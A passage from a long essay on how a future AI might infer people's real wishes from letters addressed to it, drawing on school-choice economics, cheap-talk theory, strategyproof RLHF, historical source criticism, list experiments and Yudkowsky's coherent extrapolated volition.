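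For paid-lunch families, the estimated appeal of Graham & Parks was similar under the three assumptions (1.93, 1.89 and 1.85 miles). For free-lunch families, it depended heavily on the assumption. They liked the school slightly less than the average school if they knew their true chances (−0.20 miles, though this estimate is imprecise), but distinctly more if they knew only how popular it was in general (+0.47 miles). The school rarely turned away free-lunch children, so families who knew that and still didn't apply presumably didn't want to go there. Families who thought they faced the same competition as everyone else may have stayed away from a school they liked.

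The same ambiguity affects letters to a future AI. Suppose hardly anyone asks it to bring back the dead. Perhaps few people want that, or perhaps many do but think there is no point in asking. Readers can't tell which from the letters unless they also know what chance of success the people who didn't ask thought they had.

The researchers also had to decide how many families were being strategic. In one version of the model, some families list schools in order of preference and the rest play perfectly. In the best fit, about 36% of families are sincere. This figure is rough because the model allows nothing between complete sincerity and perfect strategy, and assumes that both groups have the same tastes. A similar study in Barcelona concluded that more than 94% of households were strategic. It is hard to tell sincere families from strategic ones because almost any ranking would be the best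 choice for a family with suitable preferences. For the same reason, it isn't very reassuring that 97% of the Cambridge rankings were consistent with perfect play.

In this model, 78% of sincere families' children got their favourite school, against 76% for strategic families, who sometimes left the popular schools to the sincere ones. But 17% of the sincere paid-lunch children got no place, against about 6% of the strategic ones.

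### Exaggerating for free

A Cambridge family that pretends to like Haggerty best may get Haggerty, which limits how far it is worth pretending. Someone who tells an AI that they care enormously about something takes no such risk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed what a reader can still learn when messages are free and the writer has a known bias. (A proof in the paper contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected, but the theorem was right.)

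The simplest version has numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The writer knows a number θ, which might be how much they care about wilderness compared with everything else. The reader chooses an action a, such as how much wilderness to preserve on the writer's account, and would like a to equal θ. The writer would like it to be a bit higher, at θ + b, where b is the bias. Both lose the square of the distance between the action and their ideal:

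$U_{reader} = -(\theta - a)^2, \qquad U_{writer} = -(\theta + b - a)^2$

Suppose the bias is 0.05. Even a bias this small makes exact statements unreliable. If the reader believed them, a writer whose true number was 0.40 would say 0.45. If the reader expected this and subtracted 0.05, the writer would say 0.50, and so on.

Vague statements do better. Suppose writers say only that they care "a little", "quite a lot" or "enormously", and the reader responds to each phrase with the midpoint of the range it covers. For this to be stable, a writer on the border between two ranges must be equally happy with either response. Otherwise writers on one side of the border would want to switch. If $a_i$ and $a_{i+1}$ are the responses on either side of the border $\theta_i$, then:

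$\theta_i + b = \frac{a_i + a_{i+1}}{2}$

Since the responses are midpoints, each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 1/5 when the bias b is 1/20. Three ranges then have lengths x, x + 1/5 and x + 2/5. These add up to 1, so x is 2/15, and the cuts fall at 2/15 and 7/15.

| What the writer says | True values of θ | The reader's response |
|---|---|---|
| "A little" | 0 to 2/15 (0.13) | 1/15 (0.07) |
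| "Quite a lot" | 2/15 to 7/15 (0.47) | 3/10 (0.30) |
| "Enormously" | 7/15 to 1 | 11/15 (0.73) |

The writer at 0.40 now has no reason to exaggerate. They want a response of 0.45, but they can only choose between 0.30 and 0.73, and 0.30 is closer. A fourth range won't fit, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 6/5, which is more than the scale's total length of 1.

A small bias therefore leaves most of the information intact. The reader's average squared error is about 0.083 with no message and about 0.016 with these three phrases, a reduction of 81%. Most of the loss is at the top of the scale, where "enormously" covers more than half of all writers, while "a little" is quite precise. This matches the common-sense view that lobbyists are easier to believe when they admit mild interest than when they claim desperate need.

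Doubling the bias to 1/10 allows only two ranges, divided at 3/10, and the message removes 63% of the error. At a bias of 1/4 or above, the message conveys no information, because the upper range would have to be longer than the lower one by at least the length of the whole scale. A bias of 1/200 allows ten ranges.

The limit of 1/4 applies when messages always arrive intact. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) showed that occasional garbling can help. A reader who knows that a message may be garbled reads claims of low concern as somewhat higher, closer to the average, which is the direction the writer was already pushing. With a bias of 1/10 and one message in 126 garbled, three ranges become possible instead of two. The reader's average squared error falls only slightly, from 37/1200 to 36/1200, but with enough noise, some information can get through at any bias below 1/2.

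The theory also shows that communication can fail between people whose interests are identical. The survey *Signaling Games* (2007) explains that there is always an equilibrium in which free messages convey nothing. If the reader ignores letters, authors have no reason to make them informative, and if letters are uninformative, the reader is right to ignore them. An AI that dismissed all strategic writing might therefore find plenty of evidence that it had been right, at least if people knew its policy when they wrote.

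Effort can make claims more believable. When people who care more are willing to put more work into a letter, the amount of work can reveal exactly how much each of them cares. But everyone except those who care least then has to do more work than if the reader already knew how much they cared.

### Where the bias comes from

An author has little reason to mislead an AI whose only goal is to serve them. If Fred exaggerates how much he likes diamonds compared with his other pleasures, he gets too many diamonds and too little of everything else, so his bias is close to zero.

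People have a reason to exaggerate their wishes when an AI combines them with other people's. Suppose an AI asks nine people what share of the land should stay wild, and adopts the average. Fred wants 60%, and the other eight answers average 40%. If he answers honestly, the result is about 42%. If he says 100%, it is about 47%, which is as close as he can get, since he would have to say 220% to bring the average to 60%. If everyone reasons this way, nearly all the answers end up at 0% or 100%, and the AI learns who wants more wild land and who wants less, but not how much they want. The more people there are, the less each answer moves the average, and the stronger the temptation to give an extreme answer.

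If the AI adopts the middle answer instead of the average, Fred can't gain by exaggerating. Suppose the middle answer is 40% and Fred wants 60%. Raising his answer to 100% leaves the middle where it was, and lowering it would either leave the middle unchanged or move it further from what he wants. But the AI no longer learns, or takes into account, how much anyone cares.

A reader could also look for claims that rivalry distorts less, such as comparisons. *Signaling Games* describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a writer can't credibly state how large two quantities are but can credibly state which is larger. Someone who says they care enormously about both whales and forests may be exaggerating both, but they can't exaggerate a preference for whales without weakening their case for forests. So the reader should probably trust how a writer ranks their priorities more than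 how strongly they claim to feel.

This has limits. The Cambridge families, for example, misreported their order of preference because asking for one school first changed their chances at the others. An author who believes that the AI will protect whales whatever happens might put forests first for the same reason.

### A writer who wants to be understood

Some authors have no rivals to worry about and only want the AI to understand them, but they may still behave differently than they would if nobody were watching. Robotics researchers took an interest in this about ten years ago, when most methods for learning what people want assumed that the person was just doing a task.

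*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both want to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what they are. In one example, the two make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, they would make two staples when working alone, because two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00. But a robot that saw two staples would probably make 90 more, for a total value of about 47. If the person makes one of each, and the robot takes this as a sign that they value both almost equally, the total is 51, so giving up 0.02 at the start raises the total by about 4.

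People do behave like this. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had participants cross a grid with coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Participants who knew that somebody would be learning from their route went out of their way to step on the safe colours. These detours didn't help with the task, but they showed which tiles were harmless, and a learning algorithm learned more from these routes than from ordinary ones.

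An AI that reads letters as lessons treats every choice of emphasis as deliberate. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens if this assumption is wrong. They compared a literal learner, which assumes that the person is simply doing the task, with one that assumes the person is teaching, that is, adapting to a literal learner. When the person and the learner have the same goal, the possible combinations rank as follows.

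| The person | The learner assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | Teaching | Best |
| Teaches | No teaching | Second best |
| Doesn't teach | No teaching | Third |
| Doesn't teach | Teaching | Worst |

The proof has three steps. A learner that correctly assumes it is being taught responds best to a teacher, so it does at least as well as a literal learner would. A teacher responds best to a literal learner, so teaching a literal learner works at least as well as not teaching it. A literal learner responds best to someone who isn't teaching, so a learner that wrongly assumes they are teaching can't do better. When Milli and Dragan applied both learners to data from people in the grid experiments, the literal learner did better even with those who had been asked to teach, apparently because the way people teach doesn't quite match the model.

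The main danger for an AI reading human writing is misinterpreting what authors leave out. If someone writes two pages to a future AI about music and their grandchildren and never mentions animals, a reader that assumes they chose the contents carefully to teach it what they value will conclude that animals don't matter to them, whereas a literal reader will conclude only that music and grandchildren do. Since most people leave out most of what they care about, the literal reader's mistake is usually smaller. This doesn't justify taking claims at face value when authors are competing, because the proof assumes that the writer and the reader want the same thing.

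### Many people training one model

Companies now face a version of this problem with many people at once. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. The usual methods assume these comparisons are honest, but someone who wants the model to share their politics can misreport which output they prefer, much as Fred can exaggerate about land.

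Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied a setup in which several people each compare a fixed set of examples and an algorithm looks for the behaviour that makes them happiest on average. They proved that, with one existing method, a single person who misreports their preferences strategically can make the result almost as bad as possible in the worst case. In their example, that person disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by pretending to care a lot about a feature of the outputs that nobody, including them, cares about. An AI reading letters might similarly meet an intense demand about a side issue that the writer made only to gain influence.

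Ruling out manipulation entirely can also leave people much less satisfied. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a method strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others do. They proved that in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of people. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting. Roughly, it implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options. Following one person works very badly when everyone else wants the opposite, and nobody might like either of the two options.

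These are worst cases, and Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a method can do much better if we also assume that the model can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently of the others. Their method estimates each person's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and is cautious where the data leave room for doubt. It almost removes the incentive to lie and approaches the best possible result as the numbers of people and comparisons grow. But it needs many comparisons from each person. Letter writers choose their own topics and mostly write once, so for most features an AI would have no data from most people.

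### What letter writers don't know

In every case so far, people had some idea how others would use what they said or did. Cambridge had used its admissions rule for several years and publishes it on the district's website. The writer in Crawford and Sobel's model knows how the reader will respond to each message. But someone writing to a future AI doesn't know whether it will read the letter as a lesson, a bargaining offer or a clue, or whether anyone will build that AI.

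Agarwal and Somaini's method doesn't strictly need people to be right about the rule, because what a family's report reveals depends on what the family believed its chances were. But in Cambridge, the researchers could check the beliefs they assumed against real admissions. No AI has yet acted on a set of letters, so there are no past results from which to estimate what the writers expected. There is also no equivalent of distance to school, which shifts preferences by an amount researchers can measure. Without either, a reader can't easily tell whether a strong request comes from a strong wish or from a strong belief that letters work.

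People may also answer more honestly when they don't know how their answers will be used, because they have less reason to give a false answer if they can't tell which one will get them what they want. When the school district of Charlotte-Mecklenburg, in North Carolina, redrew its neighbourhood boundaries, researchers found that the quality of the schools families ranked didn't change in response that year. The district hadn't explained exactly how it assigned places, and Agarwal and Somaini suggest that this may be why its families behaved differently from those in Cambridge. For the same reason, letters written before anyone knows how an AI will weigh them may be more sincere than letters written afterwards.

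This writing isn't completely free of strategy, though, since authors who don't know the real rule often act on one they have imagined. An AI that wanted to understand Turchin would have to reason back from the AI he imagined, not from itself. His guess at his letter's effect and Chakrabarti's doubts about his own supply much of the kind of information that Agarwal and Somaini had to estimate from admissions data.

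If writers don't say what they expect, someone could ask them. Another group of economists asked families in New Haven, Connecticut, how likely they thought they were to get into different schools, and used the answers in a version of Agarwal and Somaini's method. People who write to future AI could answer similar questions about what they expect it to do with their letters. An AI reading those letters decades later would have no other good way to find out what the writers expected.

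## What does unreflective writing show that deliberate writing hides?

Readers can avoid guessing what an author wanted from them by turning to texts the author wrote for somebody else, as historians have long done. In *Apologie pour l'histoire ou Métier d'historien* (1949), the French medievalist Marc Bloch divided surviving documents into those meant to inform readers, such as Herodotus's history, and those written with no thought of historians. In the second class were the guides to the afterlife that Egyptians in the time of the pharaohs left in tombs, for a soul in danger to recite and only the gods to hear. Another example was a papal exemption that a monastery might keep in case the monks needed to show it to a troublesome bishop. Bloch called the people who left such documents "witnesses in spite of themselves", and wrote that historians had come to trust them more and more.

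Bloch valued unreflective writing mainly because historians who rely on deliberate accounts inherit the writers' blind spots. Medieval writers said little about the movement for self-governing towns and gave far more space to barons' wars than to religious life, so someone who read only their accounts would get a badly distorted idea of what had mattered. A lesser reason was that people writing unreflectively weren't trying to mislead posterity. Bloch didn't think this made them more honest, since some papal documents are forgeries and merchants didn't always tell the truth in their letters.

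Deliberate accounts are also useful, because they are usually the only records that put events in order. Bloch remarks that historians of India would be very glad to have a Herodotus. In the nineteenth century, Johann Gustav Droysen's *Principles of History* drew a similar distinction between remains, which survive directly from a period, and sources, in which people set down their view of events for others to remember. Droysen writes that remains can settle even the smallest details with certainty, but that they are accidental and scattered fragments. Someone's grocery receipts could show an AI that they bought anchovies every week for thirty years, but not that they had always meant to move to the coast.

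One text can contain both kinds of evidence. By Bloch's estimate, at least three quarters of the biographies of early medieval saints contain no reliable information about the saints. Yet they are invaluable evidence of how people lived and thought when the biographers were writing, which the biographers had no wish to explain. The historian Arthur Marwick, quoted in *Marwick on Witting and Unwitting Testimony*, calls this unwitting testimony, meaning information that writers don't realise they are passing on to historians, often because people at the time already knew it or took it for granted.

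An AI could read letters addressed to it in the same way. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a 2023 letter by Miller and his co-authors, supports its simulation argument by suggesting that people who survived the arrival of AI might keep playing historical games such as Hearts of Iron for countless years. The example also unintentionally shows that they pictured people still playing video games in a future where everything had gone well.

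The University of Basel's *Sources and Archives* traces the distinction to Droysen and to Ernst Bernheim, who developed it further, but notes that scholars now regard it as outdated. It is often hard to tell, for instance, whether someone wrote a diary for posterity or only for themselves. People who left remains also had purposes, which historians have to take into account.

The distinction also has little to do with sincerity. The University of Hildesheim's *Quellen Darstellungen Überblick* lists polemics, satires and speeches of praise among written remains, next to deeds and private letters, because all of them served some need of their own time. A manipulative pamphlet can still be good evidence for a historian, because its author wasn't trying to manipulate historians. Someone who writes to a future AI, however, is trying to influence the AI that reads the letter. So the historians'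 argument favours writing aimed at someone other than the AI, and it applies equally to a shopping list and a carefully considered treatise on ethics.

### What people won't say openly

Social scientists have looked for evidence that living people leave unintentionally. *Unobtrusive Measures* (1966), by Eugene Webb, Donald Campbell and colleagues, collects ways of studying people without asking them anything. At Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry, for example, staff had to replace the floor tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks about every six weeks, while tiles elsewhere lasted for years. Visitors who filled in a questionnaire might have named something more educational as their favorite exhibit. But worn tiles can't show whether the adults loved the chicks or were waiting for children who wanted to stay. Webb and colleagues wanted researchers to use such measures alongside interviews,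 since each method goes wrong in a different way.

Interviews can be inaccurate partly because people tend to give answers that make them look good, which is called social desirability bias. Researchers can estimate its size with a list experiment. They randomly split people into two groups and give the first a list of, say, four harmless items and the second the same list plus a sensitive item. People report how many items apply to them but not which, so researchers normally can't tell whether any one person counted the sensitive item. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.0, about 20% of the second group must have counted it.

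Gonzalez-Ocantos and colleagues (2012), in *Vote Buying and Social Desirability Bias*, used a list experiment in a national survey after Nicaragua's 2008 municipal elections. When asked directly, 2% of registered voters said someone had offered them a gift or service for their vote. The estimate from the list experiment was 24%.

Gaps that large are unusual. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (2020), Blair, Coppock and Moor pooled thirty years of list experiments, published and unpublished, and compared them with direct questions. The two typically differed by less than 10 percentage points, and on some topics by close to zero. Small gaps are also hard to detect, because the harmless items add noise. Suppose 1,000 people take part and 20% have the sensitive trait. A direct question, answered honestly, would estimate that share with a standard error of about 1.3 points. A list experiment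 with two groups of 500 would have a standard error of about 6.3 points if people's counts have a standard deviation of 1.

Blair, Coppock and Moor also list four conditions under which people will shade their answers. Respondents must have someone in mind, think that this person can find out what they answered, believe they know which answer the person prefers, and expect to be worse off if they give a different one. Letters to a superintelligence can meet all four conditions. Their writers imagine a reader that may see every word and decide whether humanity lives. They can't know what it prefers, but many seem to guess that it will like humans who are reasonable and kind. A shopping list that someone writes for their own use meets none of the conditions.

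But people in a list experiment still read the items, think about them and count. The main difference is that nobody can trace the sensitive answer back to them. So these studies are evidence for trusting answers that can't be traced, but they provide little evidence about whether to trust answers given without thinking. A carefully considered statement that nobody could trace would protect its writer from embarrassment just as well, though the writer might still exaggerate to influence the result.

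The economist Timur Kuran has studied what happens when most of a society hides its views. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he calls it preference falsification when people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. He explains sudden revolutions by arguing that each person's willingness to speak depends on how many others already are.

Imagine ten people who all privately oppose their government. One protests whatever happens. The second and third would each join if two others were protesting, the fourth needs three, the fifth four, and so on up to the ninth, who needs eight. The tenth never will. Only the first person protests. But if the second becomes slightly bolder and needs only one other, they join, then the third does, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised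 almost everyone. An AI that relied on public statements from the year before would have badly underestimated how many people wanted change.

Diaries and private conversations might show what people want better than deliberate writing does, but unreflective public writing would not. In his essay *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), the Czech dissident Václav Havel imagines a greengrocer who puts a sign saying "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. The sign came with his onions and carrots, and he displays it because everyone does, without thinking about the slogan. It is poor evidence of what he wants, except that he wants to be left in peace.

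### What letters to AI leave out

Letters to future AI tend to be about very large subjects. Byrne (2025) writes part of *An open letter to future AI* in invented computer code that lists the speed of light among its fixed reference points, quotes Carl Sagan, and assigns intrinsic value to preserving the natural world. In *I Wrote a Letter to Future AI…*, Kao describes a letter that thanks AI systems, admits to not knowing whether they feel anything, and names five qualities for them to develop, including using power justly and telling the truth when that requires sacrifice. These wishes are admirable, but a great many people would endorse them.

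*An Open Letter to the AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong, is a template appealing for empathy and cooperation, signed "Humans" unless the user fills in another name. It includes suggested filenames, such as AI_Empathy_Request_ReadMe.txt, so that people can keep a copy on their phones. An AI that found the file would learn that the phone's owner was worried and willing to take a small precaution, but very little about what they wanted to go on living for.

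Even a letter that brings up pleasure can treat it abstractly. In *Epistle to the Successor* (2025), Chakrabarti warns the AI that it may have no concept of fun or enjoyment. He says people value these things partly because they help to build communities and find mates, and partly for reasons nobody understands very well. He gives examples of what such feelings lead people to make, such as stories, poems and architecture, but doesn't mention the pleasure of a good lunch.

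Letters to AI seem to leave out food, sex, jokes, pets and grudges, though this pattern rests on a handful of examples because nobody seems to have counted. Cowen's advice to tell AIs what upsets you and what you treasure is one exception. The omissions aren't surprising, since few people would mention their pleasure in a rival's failure if asked to explain to a powerful stranger why their species should survive.

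An AI could learn things about people from the comments under the 2023 letter that would be hard to learn from the letter's plea. The commenters were mostly talking to the letter's authors and to one another. One compares the letter to a scared dog whimpering at its master and calls it pathetic. Another repeats a line from Facebook about the futility of arguing with a steel rolling machine once it has hold of your arm. A third thinks people could be useful as designers of artificial experiences, perhaps ones that mix human happiness with "kangaroo excitement". These remarks show that people sneer, and that they joke about things that may kill them.

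An AI that knew people only from such letters would know that they value survival, justice and the biosphere, and might build them a safe and just future with plenty of forests but no gossip, football or fried food. In practice, an AI that has read much of the internet will also have seen recipes and match reports, so it will know that people in general like these things. It may still not know which of them mattered to a particular author, or how much, because someone who writes two pages about justice and one line about their vegetable garden may have spent every Sunday for forty years in the garden.

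People can write deliberately about ordinary life if someone asks them to. Tetragrammaton's *Inheritance Protocol* describes a project that collects letters to future humans, online and at the Burning Man festival, because civilisations record their wars and technologies much better than what it felt like to live in them. This suggests that the gap comes partly from what letter-writers think their task is, and that a different prompt would narrow it. But the project's own questions are rather solemn. It asks what people held sacred and what they understood only after suffering, and few people will answer either question with everyday details.

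### Casual writing has an audience too

Casual writing usually has an audience, so it doesn't show what people are like when nobody is watching. A person telling a friend about a terrible date makes it sound slightly worse to get a laugh. Colleagues complain about their boss partly to show that they are on the same side, and someone with followers posts photos of the beach but doesn't mention the argument in the car. The conditions that Blair, Coppock and Moor describe can apply in any of these cases. Someone's letter to a superintelligence and their messages to friends are both shaped by their audiences, so an AI comparing them can't treat the difference as the amount of exaggeration in the letter.

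The messages are still useful, because the writer was performing for audiences with different tastes. Suppose someone tells their mother, an old rival and a future AI that they love the sea. If they had a different reason to impress each of them, and none of those reasons involved the sea, the simplest explanation is that they do love it. Bloch thought that historians should work this way, and that the deeper the facts they sought, the more they needed very different kinds of evidence that supported the same conclusion. A historian of religion, for example, needs the paintings on sanctuary walls and the furnishings of tombs as well as the theology.

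The most candid writing is also some of the least likely to reach an AI. Kao often thanks chatbots while working, but has turned off the setting that lets companies train on those conversations because they contain clients' information, so Kao wrote a public letter instead. A future AI may therefore see the carefully written letter but none of the everyday thanks. People may have good reasons to keep their everyday writing private. Bloch admitted that a medievalist reading the business letters of the Cedames, a firm in Lucca, was being indiscreet in a way that a modern firm would resent.

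How often people mention something is also a poor guide to how much they value it. They write about what annoyed or surprised them, and on social media this may get them more attention. In *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks* (2017), Brady and colleagues studied more than half a million tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional went with about 20% more retweets, though other researchers have questioned how general this is. The study measured what people shared, which may differ from what most of them wrote, but an AI that reads public posts will see a lot of shared material.

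People rarely mention what they take for granted. Suppose someone sends 10,000 messages, and 200 complain about late trains while none mention running water. They would still give up the train long before the water. Almost nobody mentions running water while it works, whether they value it or not, so the AI should infer almost nothing from the silence about how much they value it.

A reader can learn more by looking at what a remark assumes. Someone who complains about a cold shower expects showers to be warm, and someone furious that a late train made them miss bedtime wanted to be home for it. Marwick calls this unwitting testimony, and the reader has to know what to look for. Bloch points out that the gravels of the Somme were as full of worked flints before Boucher de Perthes as they are now, but nobody knew what questions to ask about them, so there was no study of prehistory.

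An AI that asked good questions about a complete and candid record would still find evidence of desires the author regretted, such as the cigarettes they bought a week after quitting or the message they sent to an ex at two in the morning.

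## Would an extrapolation of human wishes favour considered statements?

Someone who buys cigarettes a week after quitting wants to smoke and also wants to stop, but the receipt is evidence only of the wish to smoke. An AI following Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would have to take both wishes into account, because CEV is partly about what people would want if they were "more the people we wished we were". People mostly put that kind of wish into words after thinking about themselves for a while, so CEV seems to favour considered writing.

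### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky explains the phrase with an example. Fred decides to murder Steve, and says that Steve hurts other people and someone needs to stop him. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred, and that his talk of protecting others is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years, even after he stops believing in celestial beings. Because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

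Suppose the AI can't look inside Fred's mind and has only three things he wrote. In a message to his brother, he rages about Steve. In a long, careful statement, he explains why somebody has to stop Steve. In his diary, he writes that he would like to be a person who hates nobody. The diary matters most because it shows which way to extrapolate. The careful statement is the most misleading, although Fred put far more thought into it than into the message, and the AI needs the message to recognise the anger behind it. So considered writing may be the worst evidence of why Fred does things, even if it is the best evidence of who he wants to be.

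This strengthens the case for Gwern's idea of writing for the persona you would like to become. Such writing records who the writer wishes to be, which is what this part of CEV calls for, provided the writer chose the persona out of admiration and not because an AI might like it.

### Desires about desires

Philosophers were discussing such wishes long before anyone proposed CEV. The best-known account is Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, his term for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who wants to crave a drug in order to understand addicted patients, but doesn't want to give in to the craving, has a second-order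 desire but no second-order volition.

Frankfurt compares several drug addicts. One hates her craving and wants to resist it. *Frankfurt's Theory*, an introduction for students, explains that her will is not the will she wants. Another, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, acts on his cravings without caring which of his desires wins. A third is glad to be an addict. All three might buy the same drug in the same quantities, so an AI with only their purchase records couldn't tell them apart, but it could if each of them wrote one honest sentence about how they felt about their addiction.

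A wish about a wish doesn't have to come from a considered text. People often type things like "I hate that I've looked at my phone forty times today" in passing. A considered letter may also contain no such wish. A plea for survival, for example, expresses a first-order desire, however long its author worked on it.

CEV gives considerable weight to people's wishes about which of their desires should count. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation done "as we wish that extrapolated", so the AI first checks whether a person wants a certain desire included in their volition, and only then works out what that volition is. If someone writes, after careful thought, that nothing they say when drunk should count, that one statement could outweigh a thousand drunken messages.

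Letting every such statement do this would be dangerous. Suppose a man grew up believing that loving other men is shameful, and he writes a sincere, considered letter asking a future AI to disregard that part of him. He has also written love letters. If he knew more, and had grown up among kinder people, he might well be glad of the love and sorry about the shame. In that case his letter to the AI would be a mistake, much like Fred's request for the wrong box, and the love letters would be the better guide to what he wants.

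Frankfurt's theory has trouble with such cases too. It isn't obvious why a desire should count as more truly someone's own just because it is about another desire. If a second-order desire needs the approval of a third-order one, the third-order desire needs approval as well, and so on forever. The philosopher P. S. Greenspan treats Frankfurt's later idea of wholeheartedness as a way to stop this regress. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon notices the same change in Frankfurt's later articles, where having the will you want depends on which higher-order attitudes you identify with wholeheartedly. The man in the example may not be wholehearted at all. An AI could look for signs of wholeheartedness, such as whether he says the same thing in different moods and decades, but it would need much more evidence than the letter.

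### Strong emotions and settled philosophy

CEV is supposed to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky calls this agreement coherence, and says it increases when people support their wishes with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. He gives no formula, but if a strong preference counted ten times as much as a weak one, the minority in a group of 100 people would win by 100 to 60.

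Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

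Strong emotions count as well as "settled philosophy", so an extrapolation would not necessarily favour people who write treatises or long letters to an AI. Unreflective writing often expresses strong emotions best. A message that someone sends on the night their father dies may express an overwhelming wish without any philosophy. And because coherence concerns extrapolated wishes, a philosophy helps only if it would survive better information. Someone who has defended a view for forty years might still give it up after learning a single fact.

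Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky changed his mind about the rules on coherence and influence. He decided that they belonged mainly to a possible later arrangement, which he calls a Nice Place to Live, and not to the starting procedure. He worried that if changing the procedure required broad compromise, people might never be able to get rid of the compromise rule itself. He thought the rules might still have some place at the start if they didn't cause this problem. So the phrase about settled philosophy is weak support for favouring considered statements. The question of which desires people want counted is stronger support, because he left it in the starting procedure.

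Reflection might also drive people apart. Yudkowsky expects it to bring them together, since many disagreements come from factual mistakes, poor solutions to problems, or impulses that people would rather not have. *CEV*, a forum post about the tension between coherence and extrapolation, argues the opposite, because when people imagine who they wish they were, they think abstractly about distant things and their answers vary wildly. One reply concludes that human minds differ less when reality constrains them than in "flights of fantasy". Another suggests finding out what humanity's wishes have in common before extrapolating from them.

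This is partly right. Most people would accept most other people's shopping lists, but not Chakrabarti's request for only a deferral of some centuries. However, the pleas for justice and nature in other letters are as uncontroversial as the shopping lists, as long as they don't specify what justice requires.

### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, which he expects to replace with something better. One of them, distance, is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would agree at once that he wants the box with the diamond, so the distance is short. At medium distance, as with Steve, the person would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious. At long distance, the person would find the wish incomprehensible.

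Considered writing has a clear advantage here. A casual remark is usually close to what its author would do at that moment, so the AI has to do all the extrapolating. Someone who has spent months deciding whether they would want to live for a thousand years has already done some of it, through reasoning that they accept and may have written down. Their text may also show which objections they know about, which a casual remark rarely does. Yudkowsky thinks that when a friend says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", that should settle the matter between humans, though he doesn't hold an AI to the same rule.

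Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolation is. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition on bananas has some spread. Ten years of casual messages are much better evidence of spread than a single letter, which records how its author felt during the weeks of writing. If someone longs for children every spring and dreads the idea every autumn, the AI has good reason to leave the question open, but it couldn't learn that from a letter written in April.

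A considered decision about who to be can also change the spread, because so much else depends on it. Yudkowsky imagines someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. A clear statement of who this person wants to become would settle more than any number of remarks about Detroit. But if they are torn about what sort of person to be, that doubt makes everything else uncertain too.

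Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse a banana if you got one and complain if you didn't. Careful writers tend to remove contradictions before anyone else reads the text, so a letter can make its author look less muddled than they are. Someone might write an eloquent plea for solitude and then, two days into a stay in a cabin, text a friend that they are going mad. A reader would need both texts to see the muddle. This matters because Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess when spread and muddle are high.

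So a considered text is better evidence about distance, while a large collection of casual ones is better evidence about spread and muddle. The collection is also less likely to leave things out. Yudkowsky warns against giving an AI a list of ten moral principles, because human psychology has hundreds of drives and the AI would ignore any that weren't on the list. An AI that relied on considered letters might similarly miss the "naughtiness" and "juvenile mischief" that Yudkowsky lists among the things he values in humanity.

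The AI could give more weight to a person's considered statements than to their hasty ones while still counting everybody equally. This would avoid weighting people by wisdom, which Yudkowsky strongly dislikes.

### Rawls and the people who stand to gain

The philosopher John Rawls faced a similar choice about which opinions to start from. In his method of reflective equilibrium, people adjust their moral judgments and general principles until the two agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that he would admit only what he called considered judgments, made by people who are informed enough to get the answer right, are in a suitable state to do so, and want to. Rawls therefore sets aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or "when we stand to gain one way or the other". Edward (2022), in *Reflective equilibrium, considered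 moral judgments, and interests*, quotes his reason, that such judgments are likely to be mistaken or to reflect too much attention to one's own interests.

Letters to a future AI do badly by these standards. The people who write them are often frightened and stand to gain about as much as anyone can if the AI spares humanity, so a strict Rawlsian might reject them all.

But Rawls was trying to work out what is just, whereas the AI's task is to learn what people wish for. A frightened person with everything to gain can still be reliable about their own wish to live. Fear is more of a problem for the details, because someone who expects to be killed may offer concessions that they would never make calmly. An AI should be wary of taking those concessions as their considered view of what humanity owes it.

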